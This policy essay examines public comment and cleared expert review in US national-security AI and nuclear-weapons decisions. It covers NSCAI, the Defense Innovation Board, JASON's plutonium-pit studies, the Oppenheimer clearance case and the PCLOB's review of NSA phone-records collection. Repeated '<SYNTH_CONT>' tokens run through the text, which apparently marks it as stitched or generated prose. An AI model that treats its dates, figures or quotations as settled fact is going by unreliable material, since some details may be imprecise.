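The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence held its first open meeting by video on 20 July 2020, 16 months after it first met. Levine (2020), in *Increasing Transparency at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, expected the rulings to come in time to make a noticeable difference. They did in one respect, as the commission held five public sessions totalling about 15 hours and posted more than 700 pages of drafts for comment. But it had already sent its first recommendations to Congress in March. Congress adopted a number of the commission's proposals in its next defence law, and some of those may date from before the meetings were opened.

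The commission kept the classified part of its work closed. The law allowed it to attach a secret annex to its public reports, and NSCAI's *Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2020) announced two months of private discussion of a draft. The notice cited the legal basis for this and said the secret and public material were too intertwined to discuss separately. It also invited written comments, which would be treated as public documents. Because the comments would be public, people who knew the annex's subject could not safely write anything useful about it, and other members of the public had to comment without knowing what it covered.

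### Whether comments changed the commission's advice

The commission asked for written comments on 28 May 2020 without a court order, four days before the ruling on open meetings. By then it had already lost the ruling on its records, and EPIC had been pressing it to consult the public. NSCAI's *Solicitation of Written Comments by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) covered the topics that Congress had set, seven principles from the interim report and 31 more detailed judgments. It allowed four months for replies. On the last day, three research groups concerned with catastrophic and AI risks, GCRI, FLI and CHAI, jointly submitted *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020).

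The later stages moved faster. The commission released a draft of its final report in January 2021, and the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* described the release as a final opportunity for the public to weigh in. In its *Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2021), NSCAI promised to provide the papers six days before that month's two-day meeting. The commissioners approved the report at the last meeting, on 1 March, and NSCAI planned to post the papers for that meeting the same day.

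Comparing the texts with two groups' comments gives a rough idea of how much influence those groups had.

| Subject | Commission's earlier position | Comment | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Interim report criticised EU data protection law and wanted more government access to Americans' data | EPIC asked for government-wide safeguards based on international principles | Proposed risk assessments, better privacy notices and an independent auditor |
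| Legal limits on AI | Interim report called for ethical AI and respect for the rule of law | EPIC asked for express, binding limits | Proposed a task force to recommend legal restrictions |
| Autonomous weapons | January draft opposed a ban | CAIDP reported support among democracies for limits | Endorsed no ban |

It is hard to give the comments much credit for the change on privacy, which looks like EPIC's best result, because the commission had begun to address privacy and ethics before it asked for comments. In early May 2020, it recommended strong privacy safeguards for COVID-19 contact-tracing apps. By the time it issued its call for comments, it had also made ethics a separate line of work. EPIC's lawsuit and the criticism around it may have encouraged this, but the commissioners may equally have reached the subject by themselves, since Congress had told them from the start to consider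 ethics.

The task force is the most plausible sign that a public comment had an effect, because it goes part of the way towards what EPIC requested. But no published reply links the task force to EPIC's comment. EPIC complained that the commission could not "simply kick the can down the road", and a task force comes close to doing that.

The commission did not change its position on weapons. Dastin and Dave (2021), in *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons*, reported that the commission's vice chairman, Robert Work, expected autonomous weapons to make fewer mistakes than humans and so reduce casualties. Outsiders could hear and answer this argument, which would have been impossible a year earlier. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP, 2021) did answer, but its comments are dated Friday 26 February, and the commission approved the report the following Monday.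 CAIDP complained of too little public input and too few chances to comment. Its complaint had some merit, although the draft had been public for weeks when it wrote.

### The Defense Innovation Board's principles

The Defense Innovation Board, a committee of 16 technologists who advised the Pentagon, by contrast promised public consultation before it had written anything. In October 2018, when employees of several technology companies were objecting to military work, the board approved a plan for nine months of public meetings and expert roundtables on the ethics of military AI, Inside Defense reported. Eric Schmidt chaired this board too, while also leading the panel that was excluding the public.

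The Defense Innovation Board announced three public listening sessions, beginning at Harvard in January 2019, according to Inside Defense. But the outlet's *DIB kicks off public debate over AI principles for the U.S. military* (2019) described a March session at Carnegie Mellon University as the first, so the Harvard session may not have gone ahead as planned. Carnegie Mellon runs a software institute for the Pentagon, and its vice president for research, Michael McQuade, led the board's discussion of AI ethics. The board also took written comments and held an exercise for people with security clearances, who could discuss uses of AI that were off limits at the public sessions.

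The board took 15 months to produce five principles, which it approved at a public meeting on 31 October 2019. They state that military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. CSET's *Ethical AI Standards for DoD Unveiled at Georgetown* noted that critics were still concerned that AI could cause harm. The Pentagon did not have to accept any of the principles. In *Will the Pentagon adopt these five AI principles?* (2019), McQuade stressed that adoption was the defence secretary's responsibility.

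The department adopted all five in February 2020, in a form "just about identical" to the board's, according to GovCIO Media's *Defense Department Officially Adopts AI Ethics Principles*. In the board's version, quoted in GovCIO Media's *Defense Innovation Board Proposes Key AI Ethics Principles*, "humans should" exercise judgment. The department changed this to "DoD personnel will", a firmer promise about a smaller group of people. It also undertook to minimise unintended bias, rather than avoid it as the board had wanted. The board wanted people or automatic systems to be able to shut down an AI that showed "escalatory" behaviour, and the department kept the shutdown but dropped that word.

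These edits came after the consultation had ended, and two of the three give the department more discretion, so public commenters are unlikely to have prompted them. Any effect the comments had must have come earlier, in the choice of the five principles. That effect is hard to trace because public comment was one input among many and the board had no duty to show the source of each sentence. The board clearly had influence, since the department took almost all of its advice. The people who spoke at the listening sessions may have had some too, but they could not prove it.

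The board's ordinary meetings gave the public even less opportunity to comment. The March 2020 agenda in the Defense Innovation Board's *DIB Public Meeting Minutes* (2020) set aside nine minutes for comments at two minutes a speaker, enough for four people. The Defense Innovation Board (2024) received 77 written comments for a meeting in January 2024 and three for its July meeting. In July, an official reminded those present that this was "not a question-and-answer session", according to the board's transcript.

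### Since 2025

Advisory board members depend on the officials they advise to keep their seats. In April 2025 the Pentagon dismissed the members of its advisory committees, including the Defense Innovation Board, saying that the new leadership wanted fresh thinking. The Federal Advisory Committee Act did not prevent this, because it regulates how committees work but generally does not protect their members from removal.

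In June 2026 President Trump issued a memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, alongside his order on reviewing new models. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* lists the memorandum's assignments by agency. The Pentagon must review its rules on autonomy in weapons. Other officials must write a policy on the use of AI in classified and military systems, and a joint strategy for managing AI risks. The two earlier panels had consulted the public on these subjects, but Horizon describes no step for public comment. Its guide is for people considering government jobs and may have left one out, though a formal invitation to comment would be an odd omission.

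The memorandum does tell the government's personnel office to create a reserve of vetted outside AI specialists whom agencies can call on. These specialists would have better access than any commenter has had. But the government would choose both the people and the questions, much as it does with the standing panels of cleared scientists who advise on nuclear weapons.

Horizon also points to informal influence. David Sacks, a former White House adviser who now co-chairs the president's science council, reportedly intervened to delay an earlier version of the order. The council's members include Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia. The council is an advisory committee, so the Act covers its formal meetings, but not a member's phone call to the White House.

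### Commenting on work that nobody outside can see

Commenters who have not seen a secret system cannot know whether it works, what it is for or what the enemy has. The 28 groups that asked for the 2026 review rules ran into this problem. Officials can object that public comment on secret work wastes everyone's time. They are right about facts of this kind, but the objection is much weaker for comments about what the government should be willing to do.

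Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia who had recently been a legal adviser at the National Security Council, raised several questions about classified AI in an open article without revealing any secrets. In *Who's Tackling Classified AI?* (Deeks, 2023), she asked whether the CIA should be willing to use deepfakes to influence foreign elections, and whether the United States should give up some uses of AI even if its adversaries would not. She also asked how much "hallucination", the tendency of language models to make things up, security agencies should tolerate. The first two questions need little classified knowledge to answer, but the third needs some, because a tolerable error rate depends on what analysts do with the model's output.

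Her proposals, though, would not give the public a say in classified AI. For unclassified AI she favours broad consultation, modelled on Taiwan's vTaiwan process. Participants post short statements online and vote on one another's statements, but cannot reply to them, which discourages abuse. Software then groups people by how they voted and shows where the groups agree. Participants redraft statements to win support across the groups, and moderators take the results into meetings with the people affected. Taiwan used this process to settle how Uber could operate despite fierce opposition from taxi drivers.

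For classified AI, Deeks would use similar software inside the government. Officials from the defence, justice, homeland security and state departments and the intelligence agencies would receive basic training in AI, discuss realistic hypothetical cases and look for consensus. Moderators would report any consensus to senior policymakers. Deeks anticipates the objection that the security bureaucracy would be overseeing itself. She answers that it is more varied than people think, and that a diplomat and a CIA officer will see the same case differently.

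That is probably true, and Deeks's scheme would collect views that ministers seldom hear. But the participants would not be independent, because they would all work for the government whose plans they were discussing. Deeks accepts that officials will and should also hear from companies, allies and civil society groups, but she gives those groups no formal part in the classified exercise. An agency could also put the same unclassified hypotheticals to officials and the public. If 80 percent of officials accepted a use of AI that 80 percent of the public rejected, the people in charge would see a disagreement that neither survey could reveal alone.

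Agencies could also give the public more to comment on. Deeks observes that the published principles for military AI are too general to settle hard cases. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over fully autonomous weapons supports her point, since both sides could claim to favour "appropriate levels of judgment". Just Security's *Bringing Transparency to National Security Uses of Artificial Intelligence*, written while the Biden administration was preparing its own memorandum, proposes more specific disclosures. Each agency would list its national security AI systems and review its legal opinions and impact assessments for declassification. It would publish a summary of any document that redactions would make unintelligible. Each year it would report how accurate its systems were, who could use them and how many people in the United States they affected.

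Some of these figures would let outsiders raise useful objections without seeing the system. Suppose an agency screens a million air travellers with software that wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent people. The agency will stop about 10,000 innocent travellers, and if the crowd includes only ten real suspects, nearly everyone it stops will be innocent. Any statistician could point this out from two published numbers, without the agency disclosing how the software chooses whom to flag.

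Publication alone would not be enough, because agencies already publish some assessments late or with important information missing. Just Security found that assessments often appear years after a system comes into use. It also found that the FBI's assessment of its system for scoring tips from the public did not mention that the system relies on AI, so even a careful reader would have had no reason to comment on the AI.

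## Cleared scientists who advised on nuclear weapons

A cleared panel is a group of outside experts who hold security clearances, examine classified work and advise the officials in charge. Members of the public usually have to comment on such work without seeing it. The United States has used cleared panels for nuclear weapons since 1947, and their history shows when officials took the advice and what could happen to an adviser whose opinions were unwelcome.

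### The committee that opposed the hydrogen bomb

Congress created the General Advisory Committee in 1946 to advise the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body in charge of nuclear weapons development. Its nine members came mostly from universities and industry. Its chairman, J. Robert Oppenheimer, had run the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, the Commission asked the committee whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super". An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms. The Super would use an atomic bomb to ignite the fusion of deuterium, a form of hydrogen, and might be hundreds of times as powerful.

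The General Advisory Committee (1949) had excellent access to officials. Over two days in October, it heard from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission's intelligence staff and George Kennan, the State Department's leading expert on the Soviet Union. The committee thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, but that only a full test could show whether a design worked. Once the ignition problem was solved, builders could make the explosion larger by adding more deuterium, which was cheap.

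None of the eight members present supported a high-priority program to develop the hydrogen bomb. Six said it should never be built, because it might become a weapon of genocide and because existing atomic bombs were enough to retaliate with. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it, and thought the United States could probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge. These reasons were mainly moral and political, so a president could accept every technical statement in the report and still reject its advice.

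The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* records that the Commission referred the question to the president and cited the committee's advice. President Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that the work would go ahead. He had no duty to answer the committee's arguments, and did not do so in public.

The committee had also asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement of policy. The statement could describe the fuel and the scale of the destruction but leave out how the bomb would be ignited. In 2026, De Mooy suggested a similar division for AI reviews, with a public threshold and secret tests. Truman announced little more than that work on the weapon would continue, and the government kept the committee's report secret until 1974. Herbert York, a former director of one of the weapons laboratories, then reviewed the decision in Scientific American,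 25 years after it was made. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, he judged that the committee had been "basically correct".

Secrecy also hid an omission in the committee's report. The committee's ninth member, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe. Two weeks earlier he had written to Oppenheimer that he deplored the prospect but had "been unable to come to the conclusion that we should not" go ahead. The report mentioned Seaborg's absence but not his opinion, and the Commission did not learn of the letter until 1954. If the committee had worked in public, it could still have left out the letter, but a journalist could have asked Seaborg what he thought.

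### How Oppenheimer lost his clearance

The Atomic Energy Commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance in December 1953. A three-member board heard the case in private for four weeks and recommended, by two votes to one, against restoring it. The Commission agreed by four votes to one (Atomic Energy Commission, 1954).

The Atomic Energy Commission's majority opinion based the decision on Oppenheimer's character and associations. He had admitted lying to a military intelligence officer in 1943 about a Soviet attempt to get information on the atomic bomb. He was also still seeing Haakon Chevalier, the friend who had been the go-between. These were serious matters for someone with access to weapons secrets. The majority also wrote that neither the Commission nor the board had attached importance to his views in the 1949 debate.

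The board's findings make that last statement hard to accept. Time's *The Atom* quoted its conclusion that the program would have moved with "considerably more vigor" if Oppenheimer had supported it enthusiastically. The article also reported that the board found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb "sufficiently disturbing to raise a doubt". The board was judging his conduct rather than his opinion, but few advisers could be sure of separating the two. A protest printed by Physics Today warned that an adviser who feared such treatment might give advice that was "politically safe rather than technically valid".

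Some of the evidence against him had been in government files for about a decade, and officials had kept consulting him during that time. The Commission could therefore reopen the file when it chose. It did not have to refute his advice, because without a clearance he could no longer see the program he had criticised, and he still had to keep its secrets. He would have been better protected if he could have appealed to a body that had never received his advice. In December 2022 the Energy Secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the Commission's decision because the process had been flawed.

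Outsiders can judge the Oppenheimer case for themselves because the government published the hearing transcript in June 1954 with classified passages removed. The Department of Energy's *J. Robert Oppenheimer Personnel Hearings Transcripts* says the government released the full text sixty years later.

### How JASON works

JASON is a group of about 70 scientists, mostly academics, who have advised the US government since 1960. They choose their own new members, so an agency cannot fill the group with its supporters. They keep their university posts, and most would still have a living if a sponsor dropped them. According to the Los Alamos Study Group's *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports*, JASON does most of its work in an annual summer study, its sponsors have included the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the intelligence agencies and the FBI, and about half of its reports are unclassified.

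MITRE, a nonprofit company, has managed JASON under a Pentagon contract. HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, a copy of a Pentagon notice, lists the manager's duties, which include supplying classified rooms and computers, handling personnel security and submitting proposals for studies that agencies might sponsor. JASON can therefore suggest studies, but an agency has to agree to pay for them. It also works in private, without the open meetings that advisory committee law required of the Defense Innovation Board.

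An agency can influence a review's result through the questions it asks. In 1994 the Energy Department asked JASON to review its plan for maintaining nuclear weapons without testing them. The department asked about the plan's contributions to science, to the laboratories' skills and to confidence in the weapons. Mello (1995), in *Ask Few Questions, Get Few Answers*, objected that it had not asked which projects were essential or which were worth their cost. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Stockpile Stewardship* complained that questions like the department's can imply a narrow range of answers, "all of which are yes".

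Mello also argued that JASON was not independent, because many members, including the study's chairman, Sidney Drell, had close connections with the department. An agency can widen its questions more easily than it can find experts with no connections, because most people who understand nuclear weapons well learned about them through the government. Similarly, METR's evaluators often know people at AI companies.

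### The 1995 study of nuclear testing

In 1992 Congress suspended US nuclear tests for nine months and required a complete halt by 30 September 1996 if other countries had stopped by then (Arms Control Today, 2019). By 1995 diplomats were negotiating a Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, and the US government had to decide whether the treaty should permit very small explosions. The Pentagon wanted to be able to test at yields of up to 500 tons of TNT equivalent if a grave fault appeared in an important weapon.

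In the JASON study *Nuclear Testing*, Drell, Cornwall and colleagues (1995) examined the test history, known faults and signs of ageing of each weapon type that the United States planned to keep. They concluded that the weapons were safe and reliable and that the country could accept a permanent ban on nuclear tests. Several of the 14 authors were experienced weapon designers.

Their main argument depends on how the weapons work. The explosion of a first stage, called the primary, sets off a larger second stage. Fusion fuel inside the primary boosts its yield, and a 500-ton test is about large enough to show whether boosting has started. Such a test could help engineers check a primary they had rebuilt to correct an ageing problem. But they would have to test the rebuilt weapon itself, perhaps decades later, so allowing tests for only a few years would do little good. Allowing them indefinitely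 would turn the ban into a limit on the size of explosions.

Smaller tests were even less useful. Designers would have to alter a weapon drastically to keep its nuclear yield below four pounds of TNT, and a test of up to 100 tons could give a misleading picture of performance. The most serious faults might require a test of more than 10,000 tons. The country could conduct such a test by withdrawing from the treaty under its "supreme national interest" clause.

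JASON released all seven conclusions on 4 August 1995 and kept the details of individual weapons in a classified text. On 11 August President Clinton announced that he would seek a treaty that allowed no yield. He said he would be prepared to withdraw if officials could no longer certify a critical weapon. This was very close to JASON's answer to the same problem.

The timing suggests that JASON had some influence, but other factors also contributed. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Special Assistant to the President for Defense Policy* (1995), Clinton's statement credited assurances from the Energy Secretary and the laboratory directors, and nobody mentioned JASON. Robert Bell, who gave the briefing, said the prospects of negotiating a 500-ton limit were very remote. France had also indicated the day before that it would accept a complete ban. The Independent reported that Clinton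 had overruled his Pentagon advisers, but Bell said that every relevant agency had recommended the decision. JASON's most likely contribution was to show that the tests Clinton was giving up had little value. Clinton already wanted a test ban, which also helped.

Because the conclusions were public, opponents could attack them. The Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?* criticized Drell for not explaining his change of mind, since he had supported the opposite view as recently as 1992. It also pointed out that JASON admitted small tests could add to confidence in the weapons. The study's assumptions may partly explain Drell's change of mind, since one was that the country would keep to a 1992 policy of developing no new weapon designs.

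### How long plutonium pits last

A pit is the plutonium core of a primary. Plutonium is radioactive and slowly damages its own structure. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains US nuclear weapons, used to estimate that pits would last 45 to 60 years, and cited their ageing as a reason to build a new factory.

The campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico could not see the classified data behind that estimate. So it asked Senator Jeff Bingaman to propose a law requiring an independent review by people with clearances, according to the group's *Oldest U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Planned Stockpile Are Seven Decades Younger*. Congress adopted his amendment in its defence law for fiscal year 2004, and JASON carried out the review.

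Between July 2004 and June 2006, scientists from the weapons laboratories briefed JASON on their analysis of old nuclear tests, their experiments on plutonium and their computer simulations. For some of the experiments, they had sped up the plutonium's aging by adding a form of plutonium that decays faster.

The laboratories calculated lifetimes from two quantities. The margin, *M*, is the amount by which the primary's expected yield exceeds what it needs to ignite the second stage. *U* is the total uncertainty. The government can certify a weapon only while *M* is greater than *U*, so the pit's life ends when the two become equal. If ageing reduces the margin by a well-known amount *S* each year, and *M*₀ and *U*₀ are the values for a new pit, the lifetime is:

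*T* = (*M*₀ − *U*₀) / *S*

For illustration, with *M*₀ = 10, *U*₀ = 4 and *S* = 0.04, the pit lasts 150 years. If the weapon's initial margin, *M*₀, is only 5, the same plutonium lasts 25 years. Engineers can extend that lifetime without making a new pit by increasing the margin, for example by adjusting the gas used for boosting.

Hemley, Meiron and colleagues (2007), in *Pit Lifetime*, found that most types of primary had credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years. For the rest, the laboratories had proposed remedies or were already carrying them out. They also warned that much work remained on how age affects plutonium's strength during an explosion. The laboratories had estimated that most pits would last at least 85 years, according to an NNSA statement quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2006).

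David Hobson, the Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on nuclear weapons spending, said the finding meant "we can take a breather for a while". But the NNSA also wanted new pits for reasons that JASON had not reviewed. In April 2006 one of its senior officials had told Congress that a planned new warhead would require 125 pits a year even if the old ones lasted forever. In 2018 the agency adopted a plan to make 80 a year. JASON had weakened the case for replacing pits because of their age, but it had no say over whether the country should build new warheads.

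### Who pays for the advice

JASON nearly lost its funding in 2019. The Pentagon had invited bids to manage the group, then cancelled the competition on 28 March, two days before the existing contract expired. It offered to pay for a single study instead, as the Federation of American Scientists reported. Other agencies had been able to commission studies through the old contract, so its loss threatened JASON's work for them too. The Pentagon office responsible refused to discuss its reasons.

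The NNSA kept JASON going with an eight-month, $5 million contract for three studies, including one on pit ageing, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 23 No. 23*. That November, JASON sent the agency a two-page letter on pit ageing. Liang (2026) recounts in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* that the letter called for the country to re-establish pit production "expeditiously", and that the NNSA later used it to help justify its plans.

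When JASON wrote that letter, therefore, most of its money came from the agency that wanted to make the pits. There is no evidence that this affected the advice, but the letter is two pages long and gives outsiders little to check. In it, JASON also said that the NNSA was not giving enough priority to research on ageing, and Congress then required a ten-year research program, according to the Office of Senator Warren.

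A panel that wants its contract renewed has a reason to avoid offending its sponsor, as does an evaluator who hopes to be invited back. Even honest members may choose milder words without noticing. This can be the beginning of capture, in which advisers come to share the interests of the body they are supposed to examine. JASON chooses its own members, which protects it from an agency that wants to appoint friends, but the agency can still stop paying for its work.

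Congress directed the Pentagon to consult JASON "on an ongoing basis", but the Pentagon then requested no money for the group, so the House added $3 million for overheads, the Federation of American Scientists reported. In May 2026 the Pentagon was again looking for an organisation to manage JASON, because MITRE's contract was due to expire on 27 August. It planned to consider only university-affiliated and federally funded research centres, to keep the research unbiased. A separate budget from Congress, fixed for several years, would protect JASON's independence better than a new manager.

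### A summary with every line removed

JASON completed another study of plutonium ageing in March 2026, this time on Congress's orders. It wrote an unclassified summary of less than two pages, but the NNSA limited distribution to itself and its contractors. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, requested the summary under the Freedom of Information Act and in July received a copy with everything blacked out, according to its *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026).

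The version of JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) released in July had text missing, and the only exemption marked over the gaps was number 5, which covers internal deliberation. The NNSA did not claim that the findings were classified. Campaigners publicised the blank pages, and on 7 August the agency released the missing text, though not the full report.

The restored version of JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) reports that plutonium in the stockpile appears to be ageing slowly, and that the changes seen so far "do not call into question present weapons performance". The summary seems to contain nothing that would help a foreign weapons designer. But it would have been inconvenient for the NNSA, which was asking Congress for money to make plutonium pits and had given a working estimate of $25 billion for one factory.

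The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026) treated the findings as a victory and said ageing posed no risk to the existing weapons. This slightly overstates the findings. JASON was describing present performance, noted that some effects of ageing had appeared since 2010, and did not repeat its earlier figure of 100 years. It also advised the NNSA to establish pit production in case future problems required it. Nobody could have debated this in July, when both pages were blank. A law that orders a cleared study could prevent such delays by also setting a date for publishing the unclassified findings.

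### What a clearance would require of AI experts

A similar panel on AI would have trouble recruiting. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a 2025 report by the legal research institute LawAI, describes the obstacles to bringing in outside specialists when the government needs them within days or weeks in a crisis. An academic invited to join a standing panel would face many of the same problems.

A Secret clearance typically takes several months. A Top Secret clearance with access to sensitive compartmented information, which is intelligence material under extra controls, can take six months to more than a year. Many of these jobs require clearances that only US citizens can obtain, which excludes a large share of the AI experts working in America. Rules on past drug use may disqualify others or discourage them from applying. Hiring also takes three to six months, even under the faster procedures.

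Some of those procedures exclude the people who know most about current models. One lets an agency borrow staff and share the cost with their employer, but not if that employer is a for-profit company. An agency can hire company staff as consultants, but not to do the work of its regular employees.

Conflict-of-interest rules are a further barrier. Many AI specialists own shares or options in their employers, and few would sell them for a few weeks of government service. Restrictions on later work can also last long after the appointment ends. These rules are less of a burden for academics without such investments. A panel made up only of academics would be more independent, but it might have too few people who had recently trained a frontier model.

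LawAI's most ambitious proposal is a reserve corps of specialists who are cleared in advance and train together. President Trump's 2026 memorandum on AI in national security also calls for a reserve of vetted experts. Advance clearance would save months in an emergency. The clearance rules require a continuing need for access, which members of a standing panel would have.

The longest-lasting burden is prepublication review, in which officials check a text for secrets before its author may publish it. People who receive sensitive compartmented information sign a lifelong agreement to submit any writing that contains it or that they have reason to think derives from it. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld a similar agreement and let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had not submitted, even though the government conceded for the purposes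 of the case that the book revealed no classified information.

Prepublication review could burden an AI researcher more than a historian of the Cold War, who might have to submit one book in a decade. The researcher may publish ten papers a year, and if she has seen how an agency tests models for hacking skills, she may have to submit every later paper on that subject. A two-month review could make her miss a conference and let another team publish first. Some critics will reasonably stay uncleared so that they can speak freely. Nuclear policy has benefited from having both cleared and uncleared experts, since uncleared campaigners obtained the 2006 review and the release of the 2026 summary.

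### How much a panel adds to the risk of leaks

How much a new reviewer adds to the risk of a leak depends heavily on how many people know the secret already. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each insider has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking in a given year and that all of them decide independently. With *n* insiders, the chance of at least one leak is:

*P* = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

| Insiders | Chance of a leak in a year | Chance after adding 50 reviewers |
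|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 86.5% | 87.1% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 9.5% |

The reviewers add almost no risk to the large project but nearly double the risk to the small one. Companies like Anthropic have thousands of employees, but because information is siloed, perhaps only a few dozen know about a new training method. The objection is therefore weak for information most staff already have, and much stronger for the most closely held work.

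The large project looks safer to open to reviewers partly because the formula counts only whether a leak happens at all. Fifty reviewers add an average of 0.05 leaks a year to either project. The table is a fair guide if the first leak gives away everything, since later leaks then hardly matter. But if each leak reveals something different, the reviewers do as much extra damage in the large project as in the small one.

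The calculation also assumes that leaks are independent of one another, but they can have a common cause. A decision that angers the staff may lead several people to contact journalists in the same week, and a spy who recruits one person may then recruit her friends. A trusted panel could reduce the risk by giving worried employees someone to tell, although it would also be an obvious target for foreign intelligence services.

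The least realistic assumption is that reviewers and staff have equal access. An engineer who can copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, could give away the whole product, while a reviewer who reads a summary in a guarded room could reveal only what she remembers. But a reviewer who interviews every team may understand the whole project better than most of its staff. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, who passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, were physicists on the wartime project, not outside reviewers. This is only weak evidence that reviewers are safer, because the project had far more staff than reviewers.

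## The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

JASON could not publish its own summary of the plutonium research, so the agency that received it was able to black out every line. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a small US agency that reviews counterterrorism programs, is legally required to report to the public. Its members hold security clearances, and in 2014 a majority of them announced that one of the NSA's largest surveillance programs was illegal. The board has had one member since early 2025.

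### Members, powers and limits

Congress created the board in 2004 within the Executive Office of the President. A member resigned after White House staff edited the board's first report, and in 2007 Congress made the board an independent agency. It has five seats. The president nominates the members, the Senate confirms them for six-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Only the chair works full time. The others are paid by the day and usually have careers elsewhere, so they fall between outside experts and officials.

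The board can read classified documents and interview staff at any federal agency when its work requires it, and can complain to the head of an agency that refuses. It has no access to information about covert operations. To get documents from a company, it has to ask the attorney general for a subpoena. Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security* found no complaints about access in the board's reports, although it assumed that some bargaining happens in private.

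The board cannot stop a program, fine anyone or declassify a document, and nobody has to follow its advice. It must hold public hearings where appropriate and publish as much of its reports as it can without revealing secrets. Under the 2007 law, it is an agency and not an advisory committee, so the open-meeting rules that EPIC enforced against the AI commission do not apply to it.

### The telephone records program

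In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked a secret court order that made the phone company Verizon hand over its customers' call records. Thirteen senators then asked the board to investigate and write an unclassified report, according to Free Government Information. The board held a public workshop and a hearing and took written comments. The people commenting knew roughly what the program did because of the leak and the documents officials released after it.

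It worked in four steps:

1. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, ordered phone companies to send the NSA their call records every day. The records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The court renewed the order about every ninety days, according to the board's overview, which *PCLOB on NSA metadata collection* (2014) reproduces.
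2. The NSA stored the records for five years.
3. An analyst with reasonable grounds to suspect that a number was linked to a terrorist group could use it as a "seed" for a search. An NSA official had to agree, but a judge did not.
4. Software retrieved every number that had been in contact with the seed, then the contacts of those numbers, then the contacts of those.

A search of this kind spreads quickly. The board gave the example of a network in which every number has 75 contacts that have not already appeared:

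75 + 75² + 75³ = 427,575

The NSA used about 300 seeds in 2012. At that rate, searches would bring in more than 120 million numbers a year. The true total was presumably lower because contacts overlap, but nearly all of the people whose numbers were collected would have had no connection with terrorism.

The board published its report on 23 January 2014. By three votes to two, it found that Section 215 of the Patriot Act did not authorise the programme. Section 215 let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. The majority objected that nobody had linked the phone records to a particular investigation when the NSA collected them, and that "relevant" meant very little if it covered almost every call in the country. They also read the section as applying to records that already existed, not to new ones supplied daily, and as allowing the FBI, not the NSA, to collect them.

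Two Republican members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, dissented on legality, according to a New York Times report quoted by PogoWasRight. They thought the government's reading of the law was at least reasonable and pointed out that judges had repeatedly accepted it. Both joined the majority on most of the practical recommendations, such as keeping records for less time.

### Whether the program had made a difference

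Intelligence officials had said that NSA surveillance contributed to 54 counterterrorism cases, but only 12 of them involved the phone records. The board examined the classified details and asked what investigators would have known without the program. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made "a concrete difference" to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years the program had arguably helped identify one unknown suspect, a man in San Diego who had sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might well have found him anyway.

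The public could not have applied this test, because it had been told only that there were 54 successes and had no way to check that number. Brand replied that a program meant to prevent rare attacks should be judged over a longer period, and that its value could not depend on whether it had already stopped one. That is a reasonable point about a program in its first year or two, but after seven years its supporters should probably have had more results to show.

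### How much reached the 2015 reform

President Obama spoke about the program six days before the board's report came out. According to Techdirt's *Federal Civil Liberties Board To Issue Scathing Condemnation Of Bulk Metadata Program* (2014), the board had already briefed him, and it went further than he did. He wanted the government to stop holding the records, while the board wanted the program to end. The board's chairman, David Medine, presented the findings to the House Judiciary Committee on 4 February (*Statement of David Medine*, 2014), and the Senate Judiciary Committee held its own hearing eight days later.

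Very little happened over the next year. In January 2015 the board published a progress report on its recommendations. The first was to end the program, and Common Dreams (2015) quoted its entry as "Not implemented". Obama could have ended the program without Congress by not asking the court to renew the order. The board could not make him respond, but it could publish which of its recommendations he had not carried out.

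Congress banned bulk collection under Section 215 in June 2015. After that, the phone companies kept the records, the NSA needed a judge's approval for each seed, and a search could go only two steps from it. As the board had recommended, the same law required the government to publish the surveillance court's significant opinions, or summaries of them, and gave the judges access to outside lawyers.

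The board deserves some of the credit, but it is hard to say how much. A federal appeals court had ruled the program unlawful a month earlier, and Section 215 was about to expire, so Congress had to act. Members of Congress (2025) told a court that the report had been instrumental. They were arguing for the board's independence, but they were also in a good position to know.

Congress followed the board's advice only in part and gave the NSA a smaller replacement program. The board reviewed that program too, and its 2020 report found that it had cost about $100 million over four years and had twice produced information the FBI did not already have. The NSA had already shut the program down when the report came out.

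### Two reports on Section 702

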